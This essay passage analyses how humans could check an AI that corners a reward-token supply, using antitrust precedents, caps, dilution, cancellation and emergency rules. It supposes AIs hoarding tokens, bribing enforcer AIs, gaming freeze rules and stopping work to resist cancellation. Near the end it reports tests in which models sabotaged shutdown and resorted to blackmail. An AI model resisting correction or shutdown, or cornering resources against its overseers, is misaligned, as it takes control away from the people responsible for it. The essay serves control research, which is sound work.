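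Long projects raise a similar problem. In Byrnes's example, humans wait a year before rewarding the AI so that they can check for wrongdoing. If the reward loses 10 per cent a month, only 28 per cent will be left by then, and the AI would do better to choose quick tasks that are easy to check. The issuer can avoid this by having the reward start to decay when it is paid instead of when it is promised. But an AI could then build up a stock of promises that don't decay. Sixty finished projects, each due to pay 20 tokens in a different month, would give it an income for the next five years without any more work.

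Humans control each reward until they deliver it, so they could make delivery depend on the AI's continued cooperation. This would preserve their bargaining power, but the AI would have to trust them not to invent a reason to withhold what it had already earned. If it didn't trust them, it would value the promise less and might refuse long projects.

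## Antitrust law and the powers of the issuer

Caps, expiry and decay work best if the issuer sets them before any AI has gathered much. If one AI already holds most of the tokens, or has most of a profession under contract, humans could turn to competition law, or the issuer could use its control over the tokens.

### What American law counts as monopolising

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade, so breaking it takes at least two parties. Section 2 forbids monopolising a market, which a firm can do alone.

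A plaintiff in a section 2 case must prove both market power and exclusionary conduct, meaning conduct that wins or protects that power by shutting competitors out. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the US Supreme Court repeated its established test, which separates the "willful acquisition or maintenance" of monopoly power from growth due to a better product, business skill or historical accident. A firm may lawfully have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, and the Court thought the prospect of doing so encouraged innovation. An AI that held 90 per cent of all tokens because it did the best work would probably not have broken the law.

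### A conspiracy to corner cotton

Corners have been illegal under section 1 of the Sherman Act since *United States v. Patten* (1913). Prosecutors alleged that a group of traders had agreed to buy far more cotton for future delivery than the sellers could obtain in the 1909–10 season. A lower court dismissed the charges. It reasoned that the traders were not competitors agreeing to stop competing, that a corner temporarily stimulates competition, and that any effect on interstate trade was indirect.

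The Supreme Court disagreed on all three points, with three justices dissenting. It held that a corner takes a good out of normal trade, raises its price artificially and leaves users short, which does much the same harm as suppressing competition. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the traders wanted to restrain trade, because the law treats conspirators as intending the necessary results of their scheme. This rule would be useful against an AI, since nobody would have to prove what the AI wanted.

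Both sides in *Patten* agreed that a corner requires withholding the good from sale. An AI withholds safety certifiers' time if it retains them and leaves them idle, but not if it uses every review it buys. A lone AI also has nobody to conspire with. Fifty copies owned by one company might not be able to conspire with each other either, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a company can't conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. Treating the copies as one holder makes a position limit stricter, but it could also mean that there is no conspiracy to prosecute.

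### How Alcoa's growth became an offence

The strongest American precedent against accumulation by a single firm is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), which Judge Learned Hand decided for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Alcoa was the only American producer of new aluminium ingot. Its market share depended on what the court counted:

| What the court counts | Alcoa's share |
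|---|---|
| Scrap as competition, without the ingot Alcoa used in its own products | 33 per cent |
| Scrap as competition, with the ingot Alcoa used itself | 64 per cent |
| New ingot only, with the ingot Alcoa used itself | Over 90 per cent |

Hand wrote that 90 per cent of the market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and 33 per cent was certainly not enough. He chose the highest figure for Alcoa's share because the ingot the company used itself reduced demand for other ingot. Most scrap had also once been Alcoa's metal, so the company had influenced the supply of scrap when it decided how much ingot to produce.

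A court would face a similar choice with tokens. Suppose an AI holds 300 of 1,000 tokens and has paid another 300 to AIs that work for it. The AI's share is 30 per cent if the court counts the second 300 as competing supply, but 43 per cent if the court leaves them out, as Hand did with scrap.

Hand accepted that a firm might have a monopoly "thrust upon" it, or might outlast its competitors through skill, foresight and industry. He did not think this described Alcoa, which had raised its output from less than 42 million pounds in 1912 to about 327 million in 1934. He held that Alcoa had excluded competitors by always adding capacity before they could enter, even if every step was honest business, and that its modest profits of about 10 per cent were no defence.

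By this reasoning, an AI that took on every new task before other AIs could might be monopolising tokens just by working. But the test in *Trinko* protects business skill more, so a court today would probably want evidence of more than expansion.

The case was also slow. The government sued in 1937, and the court did not rule on remedies until 1950. By then Alcoa controlled less than half of the industry, according to Whittemore's summary of the ruling. The federal government had transferred aluminium plants built during the war to two competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, so new supply probably did more than the courts to end the monopoly.

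### Buying more than one needs

An AI that gathers human time buys it, and the leading case on predatory buying is *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co.* (2007). Weyerhaeuser bought about 65 per cent of the alder logs on sale in the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a sawmill that closed in 2001, accused it of bidding up the price of logs to drive competitors out of business.

The trial judge told the jury that it could find against Weyerhaeuser if the company had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep Ross-Simmons from getting logs at a fair price. The jury awarded $26 million, which the law tripled to about $79 million. The Supreme Court unanimously set the judgment aside and required proof of two things:

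- The high bids raised the cost of the buyer's own products above the revenue from selling them.
- The buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later, by using its market power to push down the price of logs.

The Court treated buying too much the same way as paying too much. It also listed innocent reasons for high bids, including stocking up in case of a future shortage.

The instruction the Court rejected fits an AI that retains certifiers to keep them from others, but the test that replaced it would miss most accumulating AIs. An AI that wants reviews for their own sake makes no product from them that it could sell at a loss. An AI that saves out of caution can give a reason the Court itself considered innocent.

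Even an AI that deliberately raised a competitor's costs might pass. In the earlier example of diagnostic software, the AI spent $2 million on idle doctors and earned $480 more on each copy. If it sold 10,000 copies, it would gain $4.8 million, so it would not need to sell at a loss. A plaintiff would do better to attack the exclusive contracts, which American courts judge under separate rules.

### How European law differs

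Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors in September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a company may become dominant on its merits, but it then has a special responsibility not to distort competition. A sustained market share of 50 per cent or more is normally evidence of dominance. Dominance is unlikely below 40 per cent, though possible if competitors can't expand. Under the guidelines, buyers can be dominant too. The guidelines list exclusive access to inputs, success in recruiting talent and compulsory professional qualifications as barriers that protect a dominant company.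 All three could protect an AI that had hired most of a country's certifiers.

European law also covers exploitation, such as unfair terms or excessive prices, even when no competitor suffers. A company whose AI used its dominance to pay doctors unfairly low fees could therefore face a case in Europe that would fail in America. The guidelines are of little use in such a case because they mainly concern sellers that exclude competitors.

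### Recent guidance on buyers and colluding AIs

American regulators have paid more attention to buyers in recent years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 10*, from the 2023 merger guidelines, warns that a merger between competing buyers can lower the prices that suppliers receive, and applies the same concern to employers and workers. The guideline would be relevant if an AI's owner tried to buy several agencies that supply reviewers.

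Competition law can also prevent people from organising against a dominant buyer. The 300 doctors would have more bargaining power if an association negotiated for all of them, but independent professionals who agree on fees may break section 1. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FTC issued a statement in January 2025 that workers could bargain collectively whatever their formal classification. Two commissioners dissented and said the statement did not indicate the agency's policy under the incoming administration.

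AIs that agreed not to outbid one another for reviewers would be a buyers' cartel. The law can deal with such a cartel if people made the agreement and used software to carry it out. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a British case from 2016 in which two poster sellers on Amazon set their software to undercut everyone except each other. That year, the EU's highest court also held that travel agencies could be liable for a limit on discounts in a shared booking system if they knew about the limit and accepted it. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* adds that companies remain responsible for what their automated systems do.

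Antitrust law is much harder to apply when AIs learn to collude without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices high, and evidence of similar behaviour after German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing in 2017. One explanation is that the programs experiment too little to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Some research suggests that forcing them to experiment moves prices towards the competitive level. A regulator could test this remedy without proving an agreement.

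The rules are still developing. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that AI agents could become a tool for collusion without explicit agreement, the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. In February, American agencies asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, including algorithmic pricing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). They were still working on the guidance in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *The Prompt* (2026), asked experts what it should cover.

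### What the law would miss

Suppose an AI saves 600 tokens from its pay alone and signs no exclusive contracts. It hasn't excluded a competitor, raised a price or made an agreement, so none of these cases gives humans a clear claim against it.

If each token works for only one AI, there may not be a market to monopolise. If a court did find one, it might well conclude that the issuer was the monopolist, because the issuer is the only supplier of tokens.

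Market share is also a poor test in antitrust law, just as it is for a cap. The 60 tokens that would let the scheduling AI outlast its hospitals are only 0.006 per cent of a supply of a million, too small a share to interest any competition authority.

Courts may leave the problem to the issuer. In *Trinko*, Verizon had already paid $3 million to the US Treasury and become liable to competitors for $10 million under regulators' orders. The Supreme Court thought antitrust law would add little where a regulator was already acting. If judges saw the issuer as a kind of regulator, they might reason the same way about tokens.

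### Issuing more tokens

The issuer can reduce an AI's share of the supply by creating tokens for others. If the AI holds H of N tokens, reducing its share to s takes

M = H/s − N

new tokens, as long as the AI gets none of them. If it holds 600 of 1,000, the issuer must create another 1,000 to bring it down to 30 per cent. When these go to newcomers, every other existing holder's share halves as well. An AI with 40 tokens drops from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, although it did nothing wrong. If the tokens all draw on the same limited hours of human attention, its savings will buy half as much.

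The issuer could protect the small holders by giving them all the new tokens, 2.5 for each one they already hold. But larger savings would make these AIs less willing to work, and the hoarder could get some of the new tokens by placing its own with allies beforehand.

The hoarder may also earn some of the new tokens. If it gets a fraction a of them, the number required becomes

M = (H − sN)/(s − a)

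If the hoarder earns 20 per cent of the new tokens (a = 0.2), the issuer has to create 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000. If it earns 30 per cent or more of them, its share never falls to 30 per cent. The issuer could refuse to give the hoarder any work, but humans would then lose the AI that may well be the best at the job.

Issuing new tokens can free other AIs from having to buy from the hoarder. It does less to restore human bargaining power over the hoarder, whose 600 tokens will still last 60 months at 10 a month unless prices rise. If the new tokens double prices, the hoarder's stock will last 30 months.

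### Forbidding resale

A ban on resale stops an AI from buying tokens but not from earning them. If the AI with 600 tokens earned 250 and bought 350, a ban would have kept it to 25 per cent of the supply. If it earned all 600, the ban would have made no difference.

The ban has drawbacks even when it works. Tokens lose some of their value as a reward, because an AI that no longer needs them can't pass them to one that does. The issuer also loses a warning sign, since a rising resale price can mean that someone is buying up the supply. And an AI can still get round the ban by paying others to spend their tokens on its behalf.

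A narrower rule would let AIs trade tokens with one another but not for ordinary money, so that an AI with a profitable business couldn't use its profits to buy up the supply. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest special currencies for AI agents, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. They want to keep a crisis among AIs from spreading to the human economy, but the same controls could also slow an attempt to corner the supply. They warn that an AI economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, and that no single actor controls how separate the two are. An issuer could police its own exchange, but it would struggle to stop AIs from trading tokens for money elsewhere.

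### Several independent issuers

If there are several issuers, an AI that captures or deceives one of them doesn't control the whole supply. But the AI may get them to bid against one another for its work. Suppose it needs 10 tokens a month and accepts any issuer's tokens. A single issuer might get ten tasks for those tokens. If two issuers bid the price up to 5 tokens a task, the AI needs to do only two tasks, and humans lose four fifths of the work.

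The issuers could agree on a common rate of pay. But the AI's owner might then accuse them of fixing prices, so they would probably need an exemption from competition law.

Designers could instead make an AI want a separate supply from each issuer, so that tokens from one couldn't replace tokens from another. Each issuer would keep its bargaining power, but any issuer could disrupt the AI's work for everyone else by withholding its tokens. The issuers would also need a shared register, because an AI could otherwise hold the maximum with each of them.

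### Forced sale and cancellation

Taking tokens from the hoarding AI reduces its share without diluting anyone else. The issuer could make the AI sell 300 of its 600 tokens to other AIs. It could instead cancel 429 of them, leaving the AI with 171 of the remaining 571 tokens, or 30 per cent.

| Action | The hoarder's tokens | Share of an AI with 40 tokens | How long the hoard lasts at 10 a month |
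|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 of 1,000 | 4 per cent | 60 months |
| Issue 1,000 to newcomers | 600 of 2,000 | 2 per cent | 60 months at unchanged prices |
| Force the sale of 300 to others | 300 of 1,000 | 4 per cent, if it buys none | 30 months |
| Cancel 429 | 171 of 571 | 7 per cent | 17 months |

A forced sale of the AI's tokens seems fairer than cancelling them because the AI receives something in return. But if it receives money, it can hire reviewers directly, and so replace its hoard of tokens with control of human time. The buyers might also be its allies. Cancellation avoids both problems but takes away tokens that the AI may have earned honestly.

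None of these actions would be enough if the hoarder were the hospitals' scheduling AI. The issuer would then have to cancel more than 540 of the 600 tokens.

### Changing the rules in an emergency

An issuer can also wait for trouble and then change the rules, as Comex did with silver in January 1980. But a ban on acquiring more tokens would put little immediate pressure on an AI that had 600 of them and, unlike the Hunts, no debts. The ban would work much faster if the tokens also expired after six months.

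Human officials may also be too slow. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so safeguards need to be in place beforehand. An issuer could, for example, automatically freeze transfers when any AI reaches 30 per cent of the supply.

An AI could use such a rule to stop its competitors from trading. If one competitor held 29 per cent of 1,000 tokens, the AI could freeze the whole market by giving that competitor 10 more. The issuer could prevent this by letting AIs refuse transfers, or by applying the freeze only to the holder above the limit. But the issuer would have to foresee the trick, and emergency powers are needed mainly because nobody can foresee every trick.

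### When an AI can trust the issuer

Suppose an AI loses 0.8 units of utility by doing a task and gains 1 unit from each token it keeps. It will do the task for one token if it thinks the chance of cancellation is below 20 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it will require at least 1.6 tokens. Higher pay makes its holding grow faster, so the next cancellation comes sooner.

The AI has good reason to worry about cancellation, because the issuer is most tempted to cancel tokens after the AI has done the work to earn them. If each of 600 tokens entitles the AI to a review that costs the issuer $100, cancelling them all saves $60,000. An AI with large savings may be doing little new work, so the issuer would lose little if the AI stopped working in response.

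Other AIs may protect the hoarder by refusing to work for an issuer they no longer trust. If their work is worth $5,000 a month to the issuer, a boycott by all of them would wipe out the saving in a year, or in five years if a fifth of them joined. An issuer is therefore more trustworthy if it depends on many AIs that can all see how it treats each one.

If an issuer has given up the power to cancel AIs' holdings, they can work for it without fear of losing their pay. But if one AI corners the supply, the issuer can only dilute everybody's holdings or try to negotiate.

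A limited power to cancel tokens would probably work better than either extreme. The issuer could promise to cancel only tokens above a published threshold, after giving notice, and let an outside body decide. If the threshold were 60, an AI with 30 tokens would be safe from cancellation, but one with 59 would have little reason to earn more. Humans would then lose some of the work it would otherwise have done, as they would under a cap.

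The body's members should gain nothing from a cancellation, or the AI could object to them as the Hunts objected to Comex's governors. An AI can't easily tell whether the body declared an emergency fairly or for its members' benefit, so it would probably trust the body more if its members held no tokens and owed no reviews.

### Enforcing the rules against a stronger holder

If tokens are entries in a register that humans control, humans can cancel them just by changing the register. The issuer can't take back a secret key that an AI already knows, but can refuse to honour it. Human time is harder to recover. A court can declare exclusive contracts with doctors void, but the doctors still have to leave a customer that pays them well, and someone else has to hire them.

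A court would normally direct its orders at the company that owns the AI. This works if the owner can control the AI and would lose more from a penalty than from giving up the corner. Otherwise, someone has to act against the AI directly. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Those tests involved the threat of shutdown rather than the loss of savings, but an AI that valued its tokens highly might resist in similar ways.

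An AI could resist a cancellation without breaking any rules. In the hospital example, it could stop working after the issuer cancelled 429 of its tokens, and its remaining 171 would last 17 months. The hospitals would run into trouble long before that. If they expected this, they might ask the issuer not to act, and the issuer would then have a power it couldn't use in practice. The issuer can avoid this by acting while the AI's stock is still below 60 tokens, or by making sure the hospitals have a replacement ready.

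Humans could also hire other AIs to enforce the rules against the hoarder. But if they paid those AIs in the same kind of tokens the hoarder had collected, the hoarder could offer them more to ignore violations. The enforcers would need a reward that the hoarder doesn't have, and the issuer would have to keep the hoarder from acquiring it.
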